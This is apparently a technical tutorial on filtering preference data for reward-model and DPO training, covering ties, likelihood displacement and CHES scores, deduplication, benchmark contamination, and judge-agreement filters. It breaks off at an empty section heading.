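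Detecting loops requires two conditions, because a song can repeat its chorus and a long report can reach the token limit without looping. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) counted an output as a loop only if it hit the token limit and contained repeated n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. They wanted to stop their models from looping when transcribing scanned pages, so they kept looping outputs as rejected responses. On 496 test pages, DPO cut the number of loops from 80 to 20 for Gemma 3 4B and from 8 to 1 for Nanonets-OCR2 3B. The training pairs also included other kinds of rejected output, so the looping examples may not account for the whole reduction.

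A pair with broken text in the rejected response is worth keeping when the policy actually produces that fault, but a pair with broken text in the chosen response should always be removed.

### Why an identical pair changes nothing

As noted earlier, a pair of identical responses changes neither a reward model nor a DPO policy. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss shows why. With $g$ for the score gap, it is

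$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_c) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_r)\big]$$

The factor in front is ½, but the two terms in the bracket are equal, so the gradient is zero. The loss stays at log 2, about 0.693, throughout training.

Pairs with identical responses still distort the reported training loss. If they make up 10% of the data, the average loss cannot fall below 0.069, however good the model gets. They also shrink the average gradient. If 8 of the 64 pairs in a batch have identical responses, the average gradient is seven-eighths as large as it would be over the other 56.

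### Why a forced label on a tie is worse than no pair

Two equally good responses are still different texts, so their terms in the gradient don't cancel. Labeling one as preferred anyway trains the model to favor whatever happens to distinguish it from the other.

Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, exactly one response has a bullet list. The judge picked a winner in 800 of them, and the bulleted response won 400 times. The other 200 are ties, and a script awards each one to the response listed first, which always came from the generator that uses bullets. The bulleted response now wins 600 of the 1,000 pairs. A reward model that could detect only bullets would learn to score bulleted responses about 0.41 higher (log(600/400)), although the judge showed no preference for them. If the script drops the ties instead, the bulleted response wins 400 of 800 pairs, and the model learns to score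 it no higher than the other.

Choosing the winner of each tie at random avoids the systematic bias but adds noise. A pipeline that trains on soft labels can do better by giving each tie a target of 0.5. The loss is then smallest when the two scores are equal, which matches the judge's verdict of a tie.

Most developers delete ties. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, counts "equal quality" as an ambiguous verdict and discards the pair. Liu and colleagues discarded pairs when their human annotators couldn't decide. In some of these, the user's question was vague and both responses asked for clarification in different words. In early experiments, they also found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn spurious cues such as text format, though they describe this as under-studied.

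Pang and colleagues tested forced ties by running DPO separately on two sets of 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. In one set, both responses in each pair had the same high score, and in the other, both had the same low score. Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 10.19% to 6.34% with the high-scoring ties and to 7.58% with the low-scoring ones. Mistral 7B's win rate rose from 1.24% to 2.42% and 1.93%, respectively, but these gains are small enough to be noise.

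Whether the tied responses were both good or both bad made little difference in that test, but it can matter more when one response really is better. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) found that pairs with a high average score trained better models than pairs with a low average score, under three ways of scoring. But as the previous section noted, DPO on pairs of two wrong answers can still improve a model. Two bad responses are a reason to look for a better response to use as the chosen one, but they justify deleting the pair only if neither is clearly less bad.

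### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Two responses can be worded differently enough to pass every string check and still give nearly the same answer. Such pairs can harm DPO training.

The DPO loss depends only on how the log-probability of the chosen response changes relative to that of the rejected one, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response from −100 to −110 and that of the rejected one from −100 to −128. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the input to the sigmoid in the loss is 0.1 × (−10 + 28) = 1.8, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.153, although the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely than before.

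Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When the chosen response becomes less probable, other text must become more probable. This is harmless if the other text is a paraphrase of the chosen response. They call the displacement catastrophic when the other text is much worse, such as a response with the opposite meaning.

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that embedding with the token's own vector. In their explanation, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may favour a third token.

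Take "No" as chosen and "Never" as rejected, and suppose their vectors differ only along one axis, where "No" sits at −2, "Never" at −3 and "Yes" at +2. The difference between chosen and rejected is −2 − (−3) = +1, so the embedding moves in the positive direction. A move of one unit changes the three scores by −2, −3 and +2. If they began at 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities change as follows:

| Token | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
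|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 3 | 1 | 84% | 27% |
| Never (rejected) | 1 | −2 | 11% | 1% |
| Yes | 0 | 2 | 4% | 72% |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss demands, and the model now says "Yes".

Razin and colleagues saw this in real models. They trained each one with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

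### The CHES score

For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_c,y_r)=\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y_c|} h_{x,\,y_{c,<k}},\ \sum_{k'=1}^{|y_r|} h_{x,\,y_{r,<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y_c|} h_{x,\,y_{c,<k}}\Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the response. The first term is the inner product of the two responses' summed embeddings, and the second is the squared norm of the chosen response's summed embeddings. A higher score predicts more displacement.

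Suppose the embeddings are two-dimensional and the chosen response's embeddings sum to (3, 1). A rejected response whose embeddings sum to (1, 3) scores 6 − 10 = −4. One with a sum of (6, 2), a vector in the same direction but twice as long, scores 20 − 10 = 10. An exact copy scores 10 − 10 = 0, so a higher score does not mean a pair is closer to being a duplicate. The score also tends to rise when the rejected response is the longer one, so Razin and colleagues used a length-normalized version for filtering.

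The formula simplifies their theorem, which gives every inner product its own coefficient. They set all of these coefficients to one after finding that most were positive in practice. The theorem also treats the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely. Even so, the score predicted displacement well. They picked groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which earlier work had linked to displacement, did not predict it.

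### Two refusals

The most serious example involves safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B refuse more unsafe requests, though both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal beat a non-refusal. If both responses got the same label, a small reward model picked the winner. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals.

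DPO on these pairs was meant only to train refusal, but it lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, and DPO on those pairs raised the refusal rates. Adding an imitation term to the loss to directly reward the chosen response also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the rates fell again when they kept more.

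The pairs that ranked highest on CHES were mostly those with two refusals or two non-refusals. Training on either type alone also lowered refusal rates. This suggests that keeping only pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal would remove many of the same harmful pairs with much less compute. For safety data, I would always apply this rule first, before computing any embeddings.

### Later tests of CHES filtering

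The case for filtering by CHES score is weaker outside safety data. Razin and colleagues themselves expected displacement to be mostly harmless in general instruction tuning. Pang and colleagues later applied CHES filtering to UltraFeedback and tuned Llama 3 8B on the remaining pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the length-controlled figure corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

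| Training pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| All | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| 90% kept by CHES | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| 50% kept by CHES | 6.16% | 11.93% |

Filtering made the results worse, and heavier filtering made them worse still. Some of the loss may come from having fewer pairs, since the comparison didn't include a run with the same number of pairs removed at random. Scoring 60,000 pairs for the filter also took about 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, compared with 40 minutes to train on all of them.

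Displacement also has causes other than similarity within a pair. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that driving the rejected response's probability toward zero can keep lowering the loss, whatever happens to the chosen response's probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of related responses in other pairs, an effect that a filter can't remove by checking one pair at a time.

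Some researchers therefore keep the close pairs and change the training. Pang and colleagues used DPO on pairs with a clear score gap and then trained the model to imitate the chosen response in the rest, which raised the length-controlled win rate to 14.42%. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make small random changes to the model's output layer and check whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. They combine the results into an update, so the model learns from the close pairs without applying the DPO loss to them. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the loss for all pairs. This reduced displacement, but benchmark results were mostly level with DPO, slightly better on coding and worse on science and mathematics.

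### Edit distance and the case for small differences

A simpler filter measures how much the two texts differ. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and dividing it by the length of the longer text expresses the difference as a fraction. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using edit distance, semantic similarity and length to pick varied responses for human annotators to rank.

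Filtering finished pairs by edit distance can delete useful pairs and keep uninformative ones. "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall" and "The Eiffel Tower is 303 metres tall" differ in one word out of seven, or 14%. "Jupiter." and "It's Jupiter." differ by one word out of two, or 50%. A filter that drops pairs differing by less than 20% would delete the factual correction and keep the pair with no real difference. Semantic similarity is not fully reliable either. In UltraFeedback, Pang and colleagues found that pairs whose responses had more distant embeddings tended to have smaller score gaps.

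Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, argue that small differences are often what one wants, provided they are the right ones. Their measure divides the difference in quality by the total difference:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

The reward margin $r_\Delta$ is the gap between the two responses' scores under a reward model, $e_\Delta$ is their edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the untuned policy. If two pairs both have a reward margin of 0.03, a pair with an edit distance of 300 and a log-probability difference of 50 scores more than twice as high as one with an edit distance of 550 and a log-probability difference of 200.

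Huang and Goyal tuned models on many datasets and compared each dataset's average edit distance, reward margin and DCRM with the improvement on AlpacaEval. Edit distance correlated with improvement at −0.51, so datasets with more similar responses tended to work better. The correlation was 0.43 for reward margin alone and 0.59 for DCRM. These correlations could partly reflect where the responses came from, since two responses from one model differ less and share a style. But they also used DCRM to choose new pairs from an existing pool of one model's responses. For Llama 3.2 1B with responses from Mistral 7B, this cut the average edit distance from 526 to 339 tokens and slightly lowered the reward margin, and the tuned model still improved.

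This is consistent with the refusal experiment. Two refusals differ in wording but hardly in quality, so their DCRM is low, whereas the one word that differs in the Eiffel Tower pair decides which response is right. *Learning More from Less* (2026) reports that keeping the least similar pairs beat random selection, but it measured similarity between charts, so the result is not evidence for preferring pairs with dissimilar responses.

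### Close pairs in a reward model

A reward model has no probabilities to displace, and only the differences between its scores matter. But a third response can still benefit by accident. Suppose the score is an inner product $w \cdot h$ of a weight vector with the response's embedding, and training adjusts only $w$. One pair then changes the score of any other response $z$ in proportion to

$$\langle h_z,\ h_c-h_r\rangle$$

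This has the same form as the effect on "Yes" in the earlier example. If the positions on the axis are the same, training a reward model on "No" over "Never" raises the score of "Yes", and enough such pairs could give "Yes" the highest score. Pairs that reject "Yes" would correct the error. Razin and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, and Huang and Goyal all used their pairs to tune policies, so the effect on reward models remains a prediction from the formula.

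Some close pairs are worth keeping for a reward model. RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks Liu and colleagues used, tests whether a reward model can tell apart responses that differ by as little as one factually wrong word. A blanket similarity filter would remove the training pairs most like that test. A better rule is to keep a close pair when a fact check, a unit test or a known edit confirms the difference. Other close pairs depend on judges, which often label them inconsistently, so the agreement filter should handle them.

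## Removing duplicates and test-set overlap

A pair can pass every check so far and still be a copy of another pair in the set. Copies within the training data give some prompts more weight than others and sometimes carry contradictory labels. If prompts appear in both the training and test data, a good test score may partly reflect memorization. Deduplication removes the copies and decontamination removes the test overlap, but both use the same few ways of matching text.

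### What can repeat

| What repeats | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The planet question appears with six different pairs of responses | The prompt counts six times |
| A response | The same stock refusal is the chosen response to hundreds of unsafe prompts | The text alone can predict the label |
| The whole triple of prompt, chosen response and rejected response | Two public collections contain the same pair | The pair counts twice |
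| A source dataset | A pool includes both UltraFeedback and UltraFeedback-Binarized | Thousands of prompts count twice, often with different pairs |

Deleting repeated responses is usually a mistake, because a response like "I can't help with that" is good for some prompts and bad for others. Counting how often the repeated text is chosen is more useful. If a stock refusal appears in 1,000 pairs and is the chosen response in 950 of them, a reward model can get 95% of those pairs right without using the prompt. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built safety pairs in which the refusal was chosen when the prompt was harmful and rejected when it was harmless, so the model had to use the prompt.

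Repeated source datasets are easy to miss because public collections include other collections. Preference 700K, a mixture of eight datasets, includes UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from FLAN v2, a collection of older language tasks. Tülu 3 also uses FLAN v2 directly.

Comparing triples won't catch all of this. Suppose two datasets have the same prompts and the same four responses to each, with the average ratings used earlier (4.50, 4.25, 3.00 and 2.75). Both choose the top-rated response, but one always rejects the lowest-rated response, while the other rejects one of the three lower-rated responses at random. Only about a third of their triples will match.

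### Exact matching

Skywork-Reward-V2 started from 40 million pairs in more than 40 public sources. Liu and colleagues represented each pair as a triple of conversation history, chosen response and rejected response, and kept one copy of each triple across all the sources. They repeated this before each round of curation. A program can do this in one pass by storing a hash of each triple and dropping any pair whose hash is already stored.

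If one source prefers response A to response B and another prefers B to A, their triples list the responses in opposite orders, so deduplication keeps both pairs. Sorting the two responses alphabetically before computing the fingerprint puts such pairs in the same group, where a script can compare their labels.

Normalizing text before exact matching catches more copies. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, did this for the prompts of a reward-model benchmark. After removing role-play instructions and non-English text, they had 4,275 prompts. They then lowercased each prompt, stripped whitespace and deleted every character that wasn't a letter or digit. Exact matching on the normalized prompts removed 712 of them.

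As with responses, normalizing can erase a difference that matters. Here it merges "Solve x + 3 = 5" with "Solve x − 3 = 5", and it still won't match two prompts that differ by a single word.

### Matching runs of words

N-gram matching tolerates small changes. It treats two texts as overlapping if they share a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The choice of n matters a lot. Take a 20-word test prompt, and suppose the training set contains a copy in which only the tenth word is different:

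| n | Runs of n words in the test prompt | Runs that also appear in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 13 | 5 |
| 5 | 16 | 11 |

A 13-gram filter misses a copied test prompt if the tenth word has been changed and every 13-word run includes that word. It also can't flag a prompt with fewer than 13 words, such as the six-word "Which planet has the shortest day?"

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues first removed every training pair that shared a 13-gram with a prompt in one of their evaluation benchmarks. About 23% of the samples flagged in this round were false positives. They then ran a stricter check that used every n-gram length from 5 to 13 and compared the full triples instead of just the prompts. Because short n-grams match many ordinary phrases, a large language model reviewed each new match, and it found no true contamination. The second check is reassuring about lightly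 edited copies, but it would miss paraphrases that share no run of five words.

In *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, an 8-gram check produced typical false positives. It flagged three of the 500 problems in a mathematics benchmark, all because of stock phrases like "find the value of x such that". Removing the three changed the model's score from 81.2 to 81.0.

Lambert and colleagues reduced such false alarms in Tülu 3 by measuring how much of the test prompt matched. A word counts as matched if it lies inside an 8-gram that also occurs in the training prompt, and the rule flags the test prompt when more than half its words match a single training prompt. In the 20-word example, the five surviving 8-grams cover 19 words, so the rule flags the copy. A 100-word prompt that shares only a stock eight-word phrase with a training prompt has an 8% match, so the rule does not flag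 it.

They applied a second threshold to whole datasets. If a training set overlapped with more than 2% of the items in any evaluation, they treated it as contaminated and removed either the dataset or the matching rows. One mathematics dataset lost 11.3% of its rows this way.

Creative-writing prompts need a different rule, since many share a template. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removes a prompt only if it matches another exactly after normalization, or if the two have overlapping n-grams and share a detail such as a quoted title or named entity. This removed only 27 of 12,999 prompts, which could be because the data was clean or because the rule was too strict.

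### Matching by meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings should point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. After exact matching, Zhou and Li clustered the remaining RMGAP prompts with a small embedding model and a cosine threshold of 0.70. They kept one prompt from each cluster, which removed another 192 and left 3,371.

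They later used the same 0.70 threshold as the minimum similarity for an acceptable paraphrase of a prompt. This is consistent, but two prompts above the threshold can still be different requests. When Lambert and colleagues tried embeddings for Tülu 3, they found it hard to distinguish paraphrases from prompts that were only of the same general kind, and chose n-grams instead.

The result of greedy clustering, the method Zhou and Li used, can also depend on the order of the data. A simple version goes through the prompts and drops any that is too similar to one it has already kept. Suppose prompts A and B have a similarity of 0.75, B and C also have 0.75, and A and C have 0.55. The method keeps A and C if it starts with A, but only B if it starts with B.

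A loose threshold suits a benchmark, where losing a few distinct prompts does little harm, but in a training set it could delete useful variety. It's worth reading a sample of the matches just above the threshold before deleting anything.

### Several comparisons of one prompt

Four responses to one prompt, ranked A to D from best to worst, give six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Each response appears in three of them. In general, K responses give K(K−1)/2 pairs, and each response appears in K−1 of them.

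*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a problem OpenAI had with pairs that share a response when it built InstructGPT, an early model tuned on human feedback. People ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses give 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass. They attributed this to the repeated responses. A response in eight pairs gets eight separate updates, which is like training on it eight times, and their models tended to overfit after just one pass.

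Their remedy was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and average the loss over them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(i,j)} \log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_i)-r_\phi(x,y_j)\big)$$

The sum runs over every pair in which people ranked $y_i$ above $y_j$. If four responses, ranked A to D from best to worst, start with equal scores, each pair pushes its winner's score up by ½ and its loser's down by ½. A wins three pairs, so its total push is +0.25 after dividing by six. B wins two and loses one, so it gets +0.083. C gets −0.083 and D gets −0.25. All six pairs contribute to one update, whereas shuffling would spread them across different points in training.

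The reward model also scores each response only once, so four responses need four scores instead of 12. A prompt with nine ranked responses counts as much as one with four, although it has six times as many pairs. The developers reported much better validation accuracy and loss.

That result comes from a 2022 experiment with human rankings and a reward model built on GPT-3. Some later models are less sensitive to repetition. Liu and colleagues trained their 2024 reward models for two passes over about 80,000 pairs, and one ranked first on a leading benchmark, though that ranking doesn't rule out some overfitting.

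For developers who use DPO, a simpler reason to avoid repeated prompts is that they don't seem to help. DPO on 383,000 UltraFeedback pairs did no better on average than DPO on 64,000 pairs from the same prompts. The larger set has almost exactly six pairs per prompt, so Lambert and colleagues used nearly every possible comparison. Scores on reading comprehension, school mathematics and AlpacaEval fell slightly as repetition increased.

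Adding new prompts, with one pair for each, did raise performance on several benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues also compared 100,000 prompts that the model had already seen in supervised fine-tuning with unseen prompts from the same sources. They found that the unseen prompts did slightly better, although their best mix contained both kinds. When the budget for generation and judging is limited, new prompts seem more useful than more comparisons of old ones, at least for DPO.

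### Copies that disagree

Suppose the same pair appears four times, with A labeled as preferred in three copies and B in one. By the earlier formula for the ideal score difference, log(q/(1−q)), the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.1. If all four copies had A labeled as preferred, increasing A's lead would always lower the loss.

Keeping the first copy is risky because, if the order is random, there is a one-in-four chance that it has the minority label. Keeping one copy with the majority label discards the disagreement, so the loss again keeps falling as the reward gap grows. Merging the copies into one row with a soft label of 0.75 keeps the target gap at log 3 and gives the pair a quarter of its former weight.

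But the right soft label depends on where the copies came from. If four judges worked independently, 0.75 is a reasonable summary. If three of the copies repeat one judgment that three collections republished, there are only two independent judgments, and they disagree, so the soft label should be 0.5, with a target gap of zero. Tracing the source datasets should therefore come before counting votes.

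Contradictions can also arise without any copies, so a duplicate check won't find them. Liu and colleagues describe cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, typically because the responses are nearly tied or the task is subjective. A reward model can't satisfy all three labels. If the pairs have equal weight, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when all three scores are equal, so the three comparisons together give the model no information about which response is better.

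### Whether deduplication improves a reward model

There is little evidence on how removing duplicates affects reward models, because none of the reward-model pipelines discussed here compares the same model trained with and without duplicates while holding everything else fixed. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates together with ties and broken pairs, so their results can't isolate the effect. Skywork-Reward-V2's strong results come from a long pipeline in which deduplication was one step. The InstructGPT finding is about how to batch related comparisons, and Tülu 3's tests used DPO rather than a reward model.

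A fair test would need at least three training sets: the full one, a deduplicated one and, to control for size, one with the same number of pairs removed at random.

Exact deduplication is still easy to justify, since it takes very little compute and keeps repeated examples from accidentally getting extra weight. Embedding-based deduplication is harder to justify because it can remove prompts that really are different and has no measured benefit for reward models.

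### Splitting the data by prompt

Repeated prompts cause clear harm when a developer randomly splits the pairs into training and test sets. Suppose 10% of pairs go to the test set, and one of the six pairs above is among them. The chance that at least one of the other five is in the training set is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%.

If the training set contains the pairs A over B and B over C, a model that has learned both will also score A above C. If A over C is a test pair, a correct answer on it is then weak evidence of how the model handles new prompts.

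Assigning whole prompts, with all their pairs, to one side of the split solves this. The grouping should use normalized prompts and cover every source dataset at once. It's also worth checking the finished splits against each other, as Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, did. They normalized Unicode variants, capitalization and whitespace, then looked for prompts in their final evaluation set that also appeared elsewhere:

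| Other split | Evaluation pairs with a shared prompt |
|---|---|
| Training | 121 |
| Validation | 904 |
| Test | 1,252 |
| Any of the three | 2,245 |

The total is smaller than the sum because some pairs overlapped with more than one split. Lin and colleagues removed all 2,245 pairs, 9% of the original 24,806.

Some of this overlap is more serious than the rest. The training data shared prompts with 121 pairs. If memorization had raised accuracy on those pairs from 70% to 100%, accuracy on the full set would have risen by only about 0.15 percentage points. Overlap with validation data matters mainly if developers use that data to choose settings or decide when to stop training.

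Two versions of UltraFeedback supplied 89% of the evaluation pairs before the removal. Lin and colleagues treated them as one family in some of their checks, since an average over datasets would otherwise count UltraFeedback twice. They also averaged results within each prompt before averaging across prompts, which can change the result a lot. If a model gets all six pairs right for one prompt and the only pair wrong for another, its accuracy is 86% over pairs but 50% over prompts.

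### RewardBench and the public preference sets

The best-known case of test-set overlap involves RewardBench, a widely used reward-model benchmark with 2,985 comparisons. In 2024 its maintainers told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in the Skywork training set might overlap with the benchmark. Those prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, generated the dataset's prompts when given only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message.

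The maintainers suspected that Llama had trained on the test prompts and was reproducing them. If so, synthetic prompts can bring test data into a training set without anyone copying it, and checking the names of the source datasets won't reveal the problem.

Liu and colleagues ran the maintainers' script, which looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words, on their own data and on two other public sets:

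| Training set | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts that match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, v0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, v0.2 | 460 | 445 |

Version 0.2 leaves out the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra but not those from other sources. This removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%. Counting deleted training rows can therefore make a test look much cleaner than it is. According to the blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, the first release had no version label until the second appeared, so "Skywork 80K" in an early paper may well mean the contaminated set.

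Surprisingly, reward models retrained on the cleaner version scored higher on RewardBench:

| RewardBench score | Llama 3.1 8B, v0.1 | Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2 | Gemma 2 27B, v0.1 | Gemma 2 27B, v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |

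Removing all the remaining matches gave nearly the same scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the deleted pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. They did not compare this with deleting the same number of pairs at random, and gains of 0.5 and 0.6 points are small, so the explanation remains a guess.

The script matched prompts but not responses, which may be why the overlap didn't inflate the scores. A reward model trained on a test prompt with other responses won't necessarily score the better test response higher. Leaked answers, however, can inflate scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7B model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples.

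Decontamination should also cover the benchmarks that reward-model tests take their prompts from. RM-Bench and RMGAP both use HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so training pairs built from HumanEval could affect both tests. *RewardBench 2* (2025) avoids this by using new prompts written by people. It also points out that if a reward-model benchmark and a policy benchmark share prompts, contamination might make scores on one appear to predict scores on the other.

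## Keeping only pairs on which judges agree

The steps so far leave pairs that are intact and distinct, but some still have the worse response labelled as chosen. An agreement filter tries to remove these by comparing several verdicts on each pair and keeping the pair only if the verdicts match. This requires no human labels, but it relies on the assumption that wrong verdicts are less likely to be repeated than right ones. The table lists five versions of this filter.

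| Filter | What changes between verdicts | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Order swap | The position of the two responses | Any error that doesn't depend on position |
| Repeated sampling | The random choices made while the judge writes | Any error the judge makes every time |
| Panel of judges | The judge model | Errors that the models share |
| Reward-model check | The model and the way it judges | Errors the reward model learned from similar labels |
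| Cycle removal | Nothing; the filter compares verdicts across pairs | Errors that fit a consistent ranking, such as always preferring the longer response |

### Swapping the order

The judge compares responses A and B twice, once with each response first. A script matches each verdict, which names a position ("the first one"), to the response in that position. It keeps the pair only if the same response won both times. Lee and colleagues instead averaged the two judgments, which keeps every pair.

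Discarding pairs where the judge's choice changes when the responses are swapped works best against pure position bias. Suppose a judge can tell which response is better in 70 of 100 pairs and picks whichever comes first in the other 30. Swapping the order changes its choice in exactly those 30, so the 70 labels that remain are all correct.

Other errors are harder to catch. If a judge is right 80% of the time in each order and its errors are independent, it is right in both orders on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and wrong in both on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The filter keeps 68% of the pairs, and 94% of those have the right label.

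Now suppose that the judge gets 15% of pairs wrong in both orders, perhaps because the worse answer sounds more confident. To be 80% accurate overall, the judge must be right about 94% of the time on the remaining pairs. If its errors on those pairs are independent between the two orders, it is right twice on 75.3% of all pairs and wrong twice on 15.3%. The filter keeps 91% of the pairs, but only 83% of those have the right label.

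In general, let $a$ be the judge's accuracy, $e = 1-a$ its error rate, and $\rho$ the correlation between its errors in the two orders. Then

$$\text{share kept} = 1 - 2ae(1-\rho), \qquad \text{share of kept labels that are right} = \frac{a^2 + \rho\,ae}{1 - 2ae(1-\rho)}$$

For a judge with 80% accuracy, this gives:

| Error correlation | Pairs kept | Kept pairs with the right label |
|---|---|---|
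| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 0.75 | 92% | 83% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

The example in which 15% of pairs fool the judge corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. A high retention rate can therefore be misleading. If two judges are equally accurate, the one whose verdicts change less often after the swap leaves more wrong labels in the set.

Swapping the order of the responses can also test parts of a verdict. In *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026), a judge compares two code responses on a list of criteria written for the task, and a final call to the same model weighs the results. The researchers repeated each criterion verdict with the responses swapped and dropped those that changed. They report removing about a third of 75,177 verdicts, although their totals before and after imply about a quarter.

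Before the filter, the judge favoured the first response on 44.4% of criteria and the second on 31.5%. Afterwards the figures were 40.3% and 42.0%, so the position bias had almost disappeared. The judge's agreement with human preferences rose only from 63.6% to 64.6%, so most of its errors apparently had causes other than position.

Filtering by criterion could keep pairs that an ordinary swap test would discard. If the overall verdict flips when the responses are swapped, but the judge finds response A more correct in both orders, a developer can keep the pair and label it by correctness. This is untested as a way to clean training data, because the CriterAlign experiments measured only the judge's accuracy.

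### Asking the same judge several times

A language model judge samples its text at random, so it can give different verdicts on the same input. Repeated sampling, also called self-consistency, means collecting several verdicts and keeping the pair if enough of them match.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, filtered pairs of mathematical solutions this way. A large model judged each pair eight times, choosing among "A is better", "B is better", "both good" and "both bad". The researchers kept a pair if at least five verdicts matched, which left 77,657 of 90,970 pairs (85%). They used these pairs to teach a model to compare solutions, rather than to train a reward model or run DPO.

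Five out of eight is a lenient threshold when the judge is torn between two options. If it effectively tosses a coin, at least five verdicts will match 73% of the time. Suppose a judge is always right on 70% of pairs, always wrong on 10%, and tosses a coin on the other 20%. Its overall accuracy is 80%, and different thresholds have these effects:

| Matching verdicts required | Coin-toss pairs that pass | All pairs kept | Kept pairs with the right label |
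|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 73% | 95% | 82% |
| 6 of 8 | 29% | 86% | 85% |
| 7 of 8 | 7% | 81% | 87% |
| 8 of 8 | 1% | 80% | 87% |

Stricter thresholds remove nearly all the pairs on which the judge's verdict is random, but they never remove the 10% of pairs on which the judge is always wrong. Collecting 80 verdicts instead of eight wouldn't remove them either.

The order of the responses should also vary between the eight calls. Randomising it once per pair balances position bias over the whole dataset, but a judge that favours the first response can still give the same wrong verdict on a pair all eight times. Making four calls in each order keeps the total at eight and checks for agreement across both repeated calls and response orders.

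### Using a panel of different judges

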